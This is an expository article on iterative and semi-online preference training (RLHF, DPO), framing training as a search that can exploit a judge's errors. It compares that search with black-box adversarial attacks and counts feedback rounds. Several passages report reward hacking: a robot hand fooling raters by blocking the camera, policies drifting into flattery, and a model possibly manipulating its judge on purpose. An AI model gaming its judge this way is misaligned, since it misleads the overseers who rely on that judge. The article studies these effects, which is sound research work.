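# Iterative and semi-online preference training: how adaptive it is, and how hard it presses on its judges

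## Preference training as a search for what a judge approves

Preference training changes a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text and has been trained on example answers. People can often recognise the better of two answers even when they could not easily write a good one or explain what makes it good. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: people evaluate the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their evaluations, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from that second model.

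The *policy* is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. A *judge* is whatever decides which answer is better, and a *rater* is a human judge. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two answers to it and the judge's verdict. A *reward model* is trained on many such verdicts to score any answer, and then replaces the raters as the judge.

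Preference training moves the policy towards answers the judge prefers, so it can be seen as a search for what the judge approves. This mostly produces better answers. But if the judge consistently errs, for example by favouring long or confident answers, training also makes answers that exploit the error more frequent. Some methods consult the judge only once, before training begins, others consult it after every update, and many fall in between. It is far from clear how much consulting the judge more often increases the exploitation of its errors.

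### From verdicts to a loss

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead wins 95%. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. A reward is therefore just the score that best explains the verdicts, so if raters like longer answers, longer answers get higher rewards.

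The policy then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved. To compute it, one takes the answers that the trained policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For a feel of the scale, suppose that a system draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. Its KL divergence has the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to about 1.4 for the best of ten and about 6 for the best of a thousand. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

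In 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to reach the same objective without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turn this around and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

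$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). The expression in the large brackets is the margin by which the policy, interpreted as a reward model, scores the preferred answer above the rejected one.

For example, suppose a prompt asks why leaves turn red, and the rater prefers a long, confident answer to a short one. The reference policy gives the long answer a log-probability of −40 and the short one −38, so the model was initially about seven times more likely to write the short one. Let $\beta$ be 0.1.

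| State of the policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | σ(margin) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| After some training | −37 | −43 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 |
| Another possible outcome | −42 | −50 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the preferred answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8. The long answer is now about 400 times likelier than the short one. The pair's weight in the gradient, which is one minus the value in the fifth column, has fallen from 0.50 to 0.31. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest weights.

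The third row has the lowest loss, though the preferred answer has become about seven times less likely than at the start. DPO rewards widening the gap between the two answers, even if the preferred one becomes less likely. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert describes this as a known weakness and suggests it may be one reason why methods that judge fresh answers can do better. Some of the lost probability may go to answers that no judge ever compared.

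The arithmetic is also the same whether the long answer was right or wrong. Truth enters only through the rater.

### Overoptimisation

A policy is *overoptimising* when further training keeps raising its score from a reward model while its true quality stalls or falls. Researchers had reported cases of this for years, but according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the only earlier systematic study was *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

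The obstacle had been cost, since measuring true quality along a whole training run takes a great many human labels. Gao and his co-authors, all at OpenAI, let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and watched what happened to the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

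$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty in the objective above. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it up to $n$ = 60,000. It held, so it has better support than a curve fitted after the fact.

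Larger proxies overoptimised less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare how hard different methods press on a proxy.

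Part of the gap between proxy and gold score comes from selecting on noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, when answers are picked for high proxy scores, on average half of the apparent gain is real and half is noise. Under that assumption, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in the gold score, which the researchers attribute mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping.

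Fresh labels might therefore matter. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula implies that if developers split the same distance $d$ into $k$ stages and trained a new reward model before each, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of stages would add the same amount. They did not test this result, which assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage. Under the formula, adding stages also leaves the lucky-noise part of the gap unchanged.

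Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a dataset of summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and when the penalty was weak they peaked after about a quarter of the data. The effect was strongest in the smallest model. GPT-4 has its own biases as a judge, so the true curve may look different.

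In the most recent work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, allowing more divergence does not raise the attainable gain unless there are also more comparisons. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the results closely, though $\log M$ did about as well in several of the runs. That 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. They also assume that the pairs are fixed without any knowledge of the rewards, and leave open what happens when earlier verdicts influence which pairs come next.

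All of these experiments use a model as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real labels can themselves differ from what people want, and experiments with a gold model cannot show that difference.

### Attacks on a classifier that shows only its outputs

Researchers who study *adversarial examples*, images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, have spent years counting how many queries it takes to find a model's mistakes. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot look inside the classifier and can only submit images and read the outputs. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them partly by whether the attacker can query the target classifier and adapt to its outputs.

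In a *transfer attack*, the attacker does not query the target. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, finds an image that fools it, and hopes that the image fools the target too. Whether it does depends on how alike the two models are. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) notes that such images often fail to transfer, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

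In a *one-batch attack*, the attacker writes down every question before seeing any answer. The standard version nudges each input value of the image in turn, records how the classifier's score changes, and uses all the replies together to work out which way to push. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) point out in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* that images in a common benchmark have 268,203 input values, so the attack needs about that many questions. They object that the questions "are not adaptive", and that an attacker who used the replies so far to choose the next question could manage with fewer. Their own method guesses a direction for every input value, flips large blocks of the guesses, keeps a flip if it helps, and moves on to smaller blocks. It outperformed the leading attacks of the time within a limit of 10,000 questions per image.

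That is a *sequential attack*, where each question depends on the answers before it. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues works in small batches. It tries random variations of the current image, estimates from the scores which direction helps, takes a step, and repeats from the new image. Its results on one classifier show how much depends on what the replies contain:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median number of questions |
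|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Methods have improved since 2018, but attackers who see only the label still often need up to tens of thousands of queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) reports that query-based attacks often have higher success rates than transfer attacks but need more queries to the target.

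### Where preference training resembles an attack

If the judge takes the place of the classifier, each preference pair is a query to the judge. The judge returns a single bit, which of the two answers is better, so its feedback is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. DPO on a fixed dataset resembles a one-batch attack, since all the pairs exist before training starts. If developers let the partly trained policy write new answers and send those to the judge, later queries depend on earlier verdicts and the search becomes sequential. How adaptive the search is depends on the number of these rounds and on which model writes the answers.

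During reinforcement learning with a reward model, the policy gets a score for each of the many thousands of answers it tries, so training amounts to a sequential attack on the reward model with rich replies. The raters receive no new questions during this stage. For an attack on them, the reward model is the substitute, and whatever the policy has learned to exploit reaches them by transfer, if at all. If they later label the new answers and developers retrain the reward model, the arrangement resembles what Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack, in which replies from the target improve the substitute. The same training run can press very hard on one judge and only lightly on another, so it makes little sense to ask how strong the search is without naming the judge.

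Gao and colleagues called adversarial attacks a closely related field, but preference training differs from such attacks in several ways, some of them important.

An adversarial example is designed to make a classifier err, whereas preference training searches for answers that a judge approves, often because they are good. The comparison therefore holds only where approval and quality differ. Casper and colleagues recount such a case, in which a robot hand trained on human ratings learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. Errors are also easier to identify in attacks on images. The alteration is too small to change what the picture shows, so the correct label stays fixed and any new label is a mistake. In preference training, quality and appeal change together, so someone has to measure quality separately to tell them apart. The KL penalty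 is a poor substitute for the attacker's limit on alterations, because it restrains the distribution as a whole and a single answer can still change completely.

The DPO gradient raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. This can make a policy drift into flattery without anyone intending it, even if nothing in the policy represents the rater as a target. A capable enough model might one day manipulate its judge on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might no longer hold if it happened. Their models date from 2022, so the warning matters more now.

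Human judges are also noisy. Raters typically agree with one another on only 60 to 75% of pairs, according to Coste and colleagues, while the classifiers in the attack literature usually return the same label for the same image. Noise means that a small bias takes many comparisons to detect. If raters favour a bad habit 55% of the time, it takes about 400 comparisons for that rate to be two standard errors above an even split. But random noise averages out over many comparisons, leaving any consistent bias in place. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels, true reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, though slightly less regularly. So noise probably slows a search for errors more than it prevents one. A policy also has an advantage over an attacker, who normally works on one image at a time, because it can carry a habit learned from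 verdicts on some prompts over to prompts that no judge has seen.

Finally, the judge may change. Developers retrain reward models on the policy's latest answers and replace one AI judge with another. Raters get new instructions, gain experience or get tired. A weakness found in one round may be gone by the next. The survey by Suya and colleagues does not cover targets that change, so the attack literature offers limited guidance here.

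### Attack strength

*Attack strength* here means how much approval not earned by quality a search can obtain from a given judge with a given number of judgements. Let $A$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's, and $Q$ the same share according to a trustworthy measure of quality. Both begin at 50%. If after 10,000 judgements $A$ is 70% and $Q$ is 58%, the search has obtained 12 percentage points of unearned approval. Another method might reach the same $A$ with $Q$ at 69%, so $A$ alone cannot distinguish the two.

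In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gap between proxy and gold score plays this role, and they also read it as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. Outside such synthetic set-ups, $Q$ is hard to measure and has to come from something the policy did not train against, such as a checkable answer or an expert with plenty of time. A single training run also gives only a lower bound, since a better search might have obtained more. The success rates that attack researchers report have the same limitation.

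The definition includes the number of judgements for the same reason that the table of attacks includes its last column. A method that returns to the judge ten times often collects ten times as many judgements. If it shows more unearned approval than training on a fixed dataset, the whole difference may come from the extra judgements rather than from the chance to react to earlier ones.

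## What makes a training method more or less adaptive

A training method is adaptive when early verdicts help determine the later questions. How adaptive it is depends on the number of rounds (collections of new judgements between stretches of training), the sampling policy (the model that writes the responses), and which judge answers the later questions. Researchers often use one word for all of this, "online" or "iterative", and don't agree on what the word means.

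### Rounds and the sampling policy

Extra rounds make a method more adaptive only if the verdicts affect what the judge sees later. Suppose a company pays raters every week for a year to compare answers from another company's model. The raters' verdicts don't change which answers they see later, so the 52 rounds are no more adaptive than a single batch. If the answers instead come from the company's own policy while it is being trained on the verdicts, each week's verdicts affect the answers that raters compare the next week.

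Having the policy write its own responses once is also not enough to make a method adaptive. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dataset from the starting policy stops being on-policy as soon as training begins, because training changes the policy. The judge then never scores responses from the updated policy.

A question to the judge also includes a prompt, and most methods do not adapt their prompts at all. Guo and colleagues take theirs from an existing dataset and say they did not study the problem of changes in what users ask. A search that also chose its prompts could steer towards the subjects on which the judge is weakest, as an attacker would certainly want to do. Training with fixed prompts is therefore less adaptive than it could be, even if it consults the judge at every update.

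### Counting rounds

Two ways of counting training rounds are in use. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an annotation frequency $F$, the number of rounds in a training run of $T$ steps, so a new round begins every $K = T/F$ steps. At the start of each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers and a judge labels them. The policy then trains on those pairs until the next round. $F = 1$ is offline training, and $F = T$ means a round at every step.

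They also hold the total number of judged pairs constant, so adding rounds means collecting fewer pairs in each. In one series of runs on summaries of Reddit posts, training takes 600 steps of 16 pairs each, or 9,600 pairs in all. The judge labels 4,800 pairs per round when there are two rounds, and 16 per round when there are 600.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) train one copy of the model while another copy writes the responses. The synchronisation interval $s$ is the number of updates before the writing copy receives the newly trained weights. Training is online at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$, where the writing copy never changes. They tried intermediate intervals of 5, 10 and 100.

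Even with a large $s$ the judge may score new answers at every step. But between two synchronisations all the answers come from the same weights, so they could just as well have gone to the judge together. They therefore count as one round, and the two measures convert directly:

$$F = \frac{T}{s} \quad \text{for } s \le T, \qquad F = 1 \quad \text{for } s > T$$

If the division leaves a remainder, the last round is shorter. For training on chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,500 steps, with 32 prompts per step and one pair per prompt. An interval of 10 steps therefore gives 150 rounds. For comparison, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes 14 weekly batches of human labels, with more than a million comparisons in total.

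| Training run | Steps | Interval between rounds | Rounds | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, $F = 2$ | 600 | 300 steps | 2 | 4,800 |
| Summaries, $F = 15$ | 600 | 40 steps | 15 | 640 |
| Chat, $s = 10$ | 1,500 | 10 steps | 150 | 320 |
| Chat, $s = 5$ | 1,500 | 5 steps | 300 | 160 |
| Chat, $s = 1$ | 1,500 | 1 step | 1,500 | 32 |
| Llama 2 | not comparable | about a week | up to 14 | over 70,000 on average |

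At Llama 2's pace, 150 rounds would take almost three years and 1,500 rounds would take 29 years. All the runs with hundreds of rounds used a machine judge.

The number of rounds is best taken as an upper limit on adaptivity, because it leaves out how much the policy changes from one round to the next. A method with 150 rounds is therefore not necessarily eleven times as adaptive as one with 14. If ten updates hardly change the policy, the judge gets nearly the same sort of question each time, and many rounds are only about as adaptive as a few. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, for instance, the policy's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 steps of 128 pairs each, though their model and settings were different. Llama 2's raters saw fewer but probably much larger changes between batches. Even 14 may be too high a count for Llama 2, since two successive batches from the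 same model would count as one round.

Online training isn't perfectly sequential either, because the judge still receives 16, 32 or 128 pairs before its verdicts have any effect. The limiting case of one pair per update does appear in theory. In the online algorithm of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), each iteration adds one new pair from the current policy, refits the reward model to all pairs so far, and then finds the best policy for the new reward model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls updating after every pair the "sequential" setting, but uses large batches instead because updating a language model takes a lot of compute.

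The reference policy can make the number of rounds look more important than it is. Recall that the ideal policy for a reward $r$ and penalty $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Some methods make the latest policy the new reference at every round. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its ideal solution, then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_k \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{kr/\beta}$$

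If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the ideal solution after $k$ rounds is the same as after one round with the KL penalty divided by $k$. The policy can therefore move further from its starting point even if the judge has learned nothing about the new answers. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, so the effect is presumably smaller, but a comparison between two rounds and one may also be a comparison between a weak penalty and a strong one. Xu and colleagues move the reference in this way. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the starting policy as the reference throughout, and remark that moving it resembles optimising the reward with no KL penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues keep the reference fixed in their chat experiments but move it in their online and semi-online runs on mathematics.

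### A frozen reward model and the raters behind it

So far $F$ has covered only one judge. Most preference training has at least two judges, the people who supplied labels and the reward model trained on their labels, and each needs its own count.

Suppose raters compare 50,000 pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the verdicts, and a policy then trains on that model's scores for 1,500 updates, with new answers for each. This process is fully adaptive towards the reward model, with 1,500 rounds, but not adaptive at all towards the raters, because they judged a single batch before the policy had changed.

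Once the 50,000 verdicts are in, the rest of the run no longer depends on the raters, because the 1,500 rounds of scoring only work out the implications of verdicts they have already given. Anyone who repeats the run with the same verdicts and the same random numbers will get the same policy, whatever the raters would have thought of the answers produced during the run. Offline DPO on those 50,000 pairs has the same property. According to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the two methods would produce the same policy if optimisation were perfect.

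In practice the two methods produce different policies. Xiong and colleagues cite several results in which having a reward model label fresh answers helped, even though people provided no new information. They suggest that a reward model may need fewer examples to learn to recognise good answers than a policy needs to learn to write them. If so, the reward model extends the raters' preferences to new answers more accurately than the policy would on its own.

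A reward model might also extend its raters' mistakes. Suppose the raters slightly prefer answers that sound confident. The reward model learns this preference, and after 1,500 updates the policy never expresses doubt. If the raters would like these answers too, the search has exploited their weakness without collecting any more ratings from them. So a method can have high attack strength against people without being adaptive towards them, as in a transfer attack. But if the raters would strongly dislike the new answers, nobody finds out until the raters see them.

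Training can move a policy far from its starting answers. Xiong and colleagues cite runs in an early Claude project at Anthropic where reinforcement learning against a reward model raised the KL divergence from the starting policy above 25. Best-of-$n$ sampling alone would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach 25, according to the formula for its KL divergence. A frozen reward model may therefore score answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

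Developers can increase the number of adaptive rounds with the raters by collecting new comparisons during training. If they do this every 100 updates and refit the reward model each time, the same run has 15 adaptive rounds with the raters and still has 1,500 with the series of reward models. Guo and colleagues consider retraining the reward model alongside the policy feasible in theory, but expect it to complicate training and add to its cost.

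Much of the research on repeated feedback uses a model to judge responses, even where the description suggests that people do it. Dong and colleagues explain online iterative learning as deploying intermediate models and asking people about their responses. They could not afford to do this, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used its labels instead. Xu and colleagues also ask how often a developer should go back to human annotators, but an open-source reward model supplied all the labels in their experiments. This was reasonable because it made the experiments cheap and easy to repeat. However, their results measure adaptivity towards a reward model, and can't show how human raters would respond to a policy trained on their preferences for several rounds.

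### Conflicting uses of "online", "on-policy" and "iterative"

Xiong and colleagues define offline learning as learning without further human feedback, so they classify proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, as offline whenever the reward model is fixed. Guo and colleagues classify the same procedure as online, because the current policy generates the responses and the reward model is available to score them throughout. They agree on the facts, but Xiong and colleagues count only rounds of human feedback, while Guo and colleagues count rounds of feedback from any source. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as online by nature but offline in practice, since people cannot rate every response.

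The disagreement is harder to settle for rejection sampling optimization (RSO). RSO draws many answers from the starting policy and uses a reward model to keep a selection that resembles what the ideal policy would write. The reward model also labels the pairs, and the policy then trains on them with DPO. Guo and colleagues count this as both online and on-policy, Xiong and colleagues count it as offline, and Lanchantin and colleagues place it nearer to online DPO but not fully online. RSO has one round with the reward model and one with the raters. It is unusual because its sampling policy is meant to imitate the end point of training before training has begun.

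Guo and colleagues compare six methods in a table by whether each works without a separate reward model, generates responses on-policy, and uses online feedback. Offline DPO and two methods with related losses are neither on-policy nor online, while RSO, iterative DPO and the paper's own method, online AI feedback, are both. Because the "on-policy" and "online" columns match in every row, the table doesn't show how the two properties differ. This follows from the definitions in the paper's appendix, where learning counts as online only if the responses come from the current policy, which also makes it on-policy except in unusual mixtures of new and old data.

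Xu and colleagues call a method online if it trains on responses from intermediate versions of the policy, and on-policy only if the responses always come from the current version. Two rounds are therefore enough for online training, while on-policy training needs a new round at every step. The distinction is useful, but neither definition covers who the judge is.

A survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include responses from the policy at earlier steps. Semi-online DPO with an interval of 10 is on-policy throughout by this definition, but only for one update in ten by that of Guo and colleagues, which counts responses from previous versions as off-policy.

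"Iterative" has the same problem. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses it to mean querying the judge in large batches. Lanchantin and colleagues describe iterative DPO as training on the whole dataset, generating new responses and starting over, and they reserve "semi-online" mainly for methods that refresh the responses more often. How often iterative DPO refreshes them depends on the size of the dataset. One pass takes about 32 steps with their 1,000 chat prompts and about 4,000 with the roughly 257,000 mathematics problems they had available for training. Refreshing every 100 steps would therefore be less frequent than iterative DPO on the chat prompts but about forty times more frequent on the mathematics problems.

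Naming the judge is therefore safest whenever one of these words is used. Below, *offline* means that a particular judge receives fresh responses once before training, *semi-online* means at intervals, and *online* means at every update. *On-policy* refers only to the source of the responses.

### Where the methods stand

The following table lists the counts separately. "Proxy" means any model that judges in place of people, whether a reward model or a general language model. A 1 in the human column means that people gave all their verdicts before training, so a 1 is no more adaptive than "none".

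| Method | Rounds towards the proxy | Rounds towards humans | Sampling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on human labels | none, as there is no proxy | 1 | other models or the starting policy |
| PPO on a frozen reward model | one for every update, or every few | 1 | the current policy, or one a few updates old |
| Llama 2 batches | many between batches | up to 14 | successive chat models |
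| Iterative DPO with a reward model | one per pass over the prompts | 1 | the policy from the end of the last pass |
| Semi-online DPO, 1,500 steps, $s = 10$ | 150 | 1 | the policy as it was up to 9 updates ago |
| Online AI feedback | one for every update | none | the current policy |
| Self-rewarding | one per iteration, but the judge changes | none | the policy from the latest iteration |
| Live user feedback | none, unless developers fit a reward model | one per released version | the released version |

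Lanchantin and colleagues note that PPO, though known as an online method, can make several updates on the same set of responses, with a correction for their age, and in practice it often does. Its interval may therefore be closer to that of frequent semi-online DPO than to $s = 1$.

In online AI feedback, a language model compares two fresh responses at every update. People may have helped train that judge earlier, but they take no part in the loop. In self-rewarding training, the policy judges its own responses. Its rounds are hard to count because each improvement to the policy also changes the judge. The method could be described as consulting one judge several times or several related judges once each. A judging error that raises the reward in the first iteration may have disappeared or grown by the second.

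Live user feedback is the only method here that could let people judge many rounds directly, without a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* suggested in 2023 that OpenAI should be able to train on users' reactions to ChatGPT's responses. Guo and colleagues also consider it technically plausible to replace their AI judge with real users, but the amount of data is an obstacle. The 2,000 steps that visibly changed their model used about 256,000 samples, far too many for one person to judge. A service that collected 100,000 comparisons a day would have enough in under three days. Its users would also choose the prompts, so the prompts could change in response to the model's answers, which the other methods in the table do not allow.

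How adaptive a training method is depends on the judge, so these methods can't be ranked on a single scale from offline to online. For example, PPO on a frozen reward model gets around 1,500 rounds of feedback from that model and one from people. A version of iterative DPO in which people label the policy's responses every week for 14 weeks gets 14 rounds of feedback from people and uses no reward model. PPO is therefore the more adaptive of the two for anyone worried about errors in reward models, but the less adaptive for anyone worried about the manipulation of raters.

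Training methods can be placed on a single line from less to more adaptive when they share a judge and differ only in the interval $s$, as when Lanchantin and colleagues go from $s = \infty$ to $s = 1$ with the same reward model. The line then shows only how adaptive each run is to that reward model. The run with $s = 10$ falls somewhere in the middle, but it is exactly as adaptive as offline DPO to the people whose labels trained the reward model.

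A round with the proxy exposes people's errors only to the extent that the proxy shares them, so adding the two counts together would not help. If a reward model copied its raters perfectly, 1,500 rounds with it would expose the same weaknesses as 1,500 rounds with them. If it shared none of their errors, those rounds would expose only its own. Real reward models lie between these extremes, and a single model may copy raters closely on ordinary answers but poorly on the strange ones that a long search turns up.

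## How much a few rounds of feedback can achieve in theory

Even with a single judge, extra rounds of feedback can matter a great deal or hardly at all. A fully sequential search, with a new round for every question, is rarely practical. Researchers in several branches of statistics and learning theory have worked out how much a search loses by sending its questions in a few large batches instead.

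### Finding where a verdict flips

Suppose someone has 10,000 versions of an answer, each slightly more confident than the one before, and wants to find the most confident version that a judge will approve. The judge approves the first version and every later one up to some point, rejects the rest, and never makes a mistake. Each question consists of submitting one version and getting one verdict.

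With a single round, the searcher has to ask about all 9,999 versions after the first, because skipping one could leave two possible answers. With two rounds, 99 evenly spaced questions divide the versions into 100 blocks of 100, and the verdicts show which block contains the flip. Another 99 questions then locate it within that block. With four rounds, nine questions per round cut the possibilities by a factor of ten each time. With fourteen rounds, one question per round halves them each time. In general, finding the flip among $N$ versions in $r$ rounds takes about $r(N^{1/r} - 1)$ questions.

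| Rounds | Questions per round | Total questions | Versions still possible after 36 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 9,999 | about 270 |
| 2 | 99 | 198 | about 28 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 14 | 1 |

A second round reduces the number of questions needed by 9,801, and the next twelve together reduce it by only 184. Extra rounds don't help someone who can ask 10,000 questions, but the first few help a lot for someone who can ask only 36.

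If the judge is noisy, the search needs more judgements but not necessarily more rounds. If raters give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, asking each of the fourteen questions once gets all the answers right less than 1% of the time. Putting each question to about 40 raters and taking the majority raises this to about 95%. This takes about 560 judgements but still only fourteen rounds, because the 40 raters can work at the same time.

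### Batched bandits

The multi-armed bandit problem is a standard model of search with noisy feedback. A learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward each time. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. In the batched version, the learner must commit to a whole round of choices before seeing any of that round's rewards.

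Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) wrote *Batched bandit problems* with clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. They studied two treatments and $T$ patients. With two rounds, the natural plan is to split the first $t$ patients evenly between the treatments and give everyone else the one that did better. The first round adds at most about $t$ to the regret. But $t$ results can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so giving the remaining patients the worse treatment may add about $T/\sqrt{t}$. These two amounts are equal at $t = T^{2/3}$, which makes the total regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

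With more rounds, the doctors can test after each one and continue the comparison only while the result is unclear. For $M$ rounds the worst-case regret is of order $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for a fully sequential learner. For a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Rounds | Exponent of $T$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
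| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of arms and proved that no method can do much better with the same number of rounds, even if it chooses the size of each round after seeing the earlier results. About $\log \log T$ rounds are enough to match sequential learning in the worst case. When the best arm is clearly better than the rest, a sequential learner's regret grows only as $\log T$, and matching that takes about $\log T$ rounds, or roughly 14 for a million trials. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), adding rounds beyond a constant multiple of $\log T$ reduces regret by at most a constant factor.

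Preference training compares answers in pairs, and the problem has a version for pairwise comparisons too. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, assume $K$ fixed options and, for each pair, a fixed probability that one beats the other. Their simplest algorithm compares every remaining pair equally often, drops any option that has clearly lost to another, and repeats with more comparisons per pair. If one option beats or ties with every other, about $\log T$ rounds are again enough to come close to the best sequential results.

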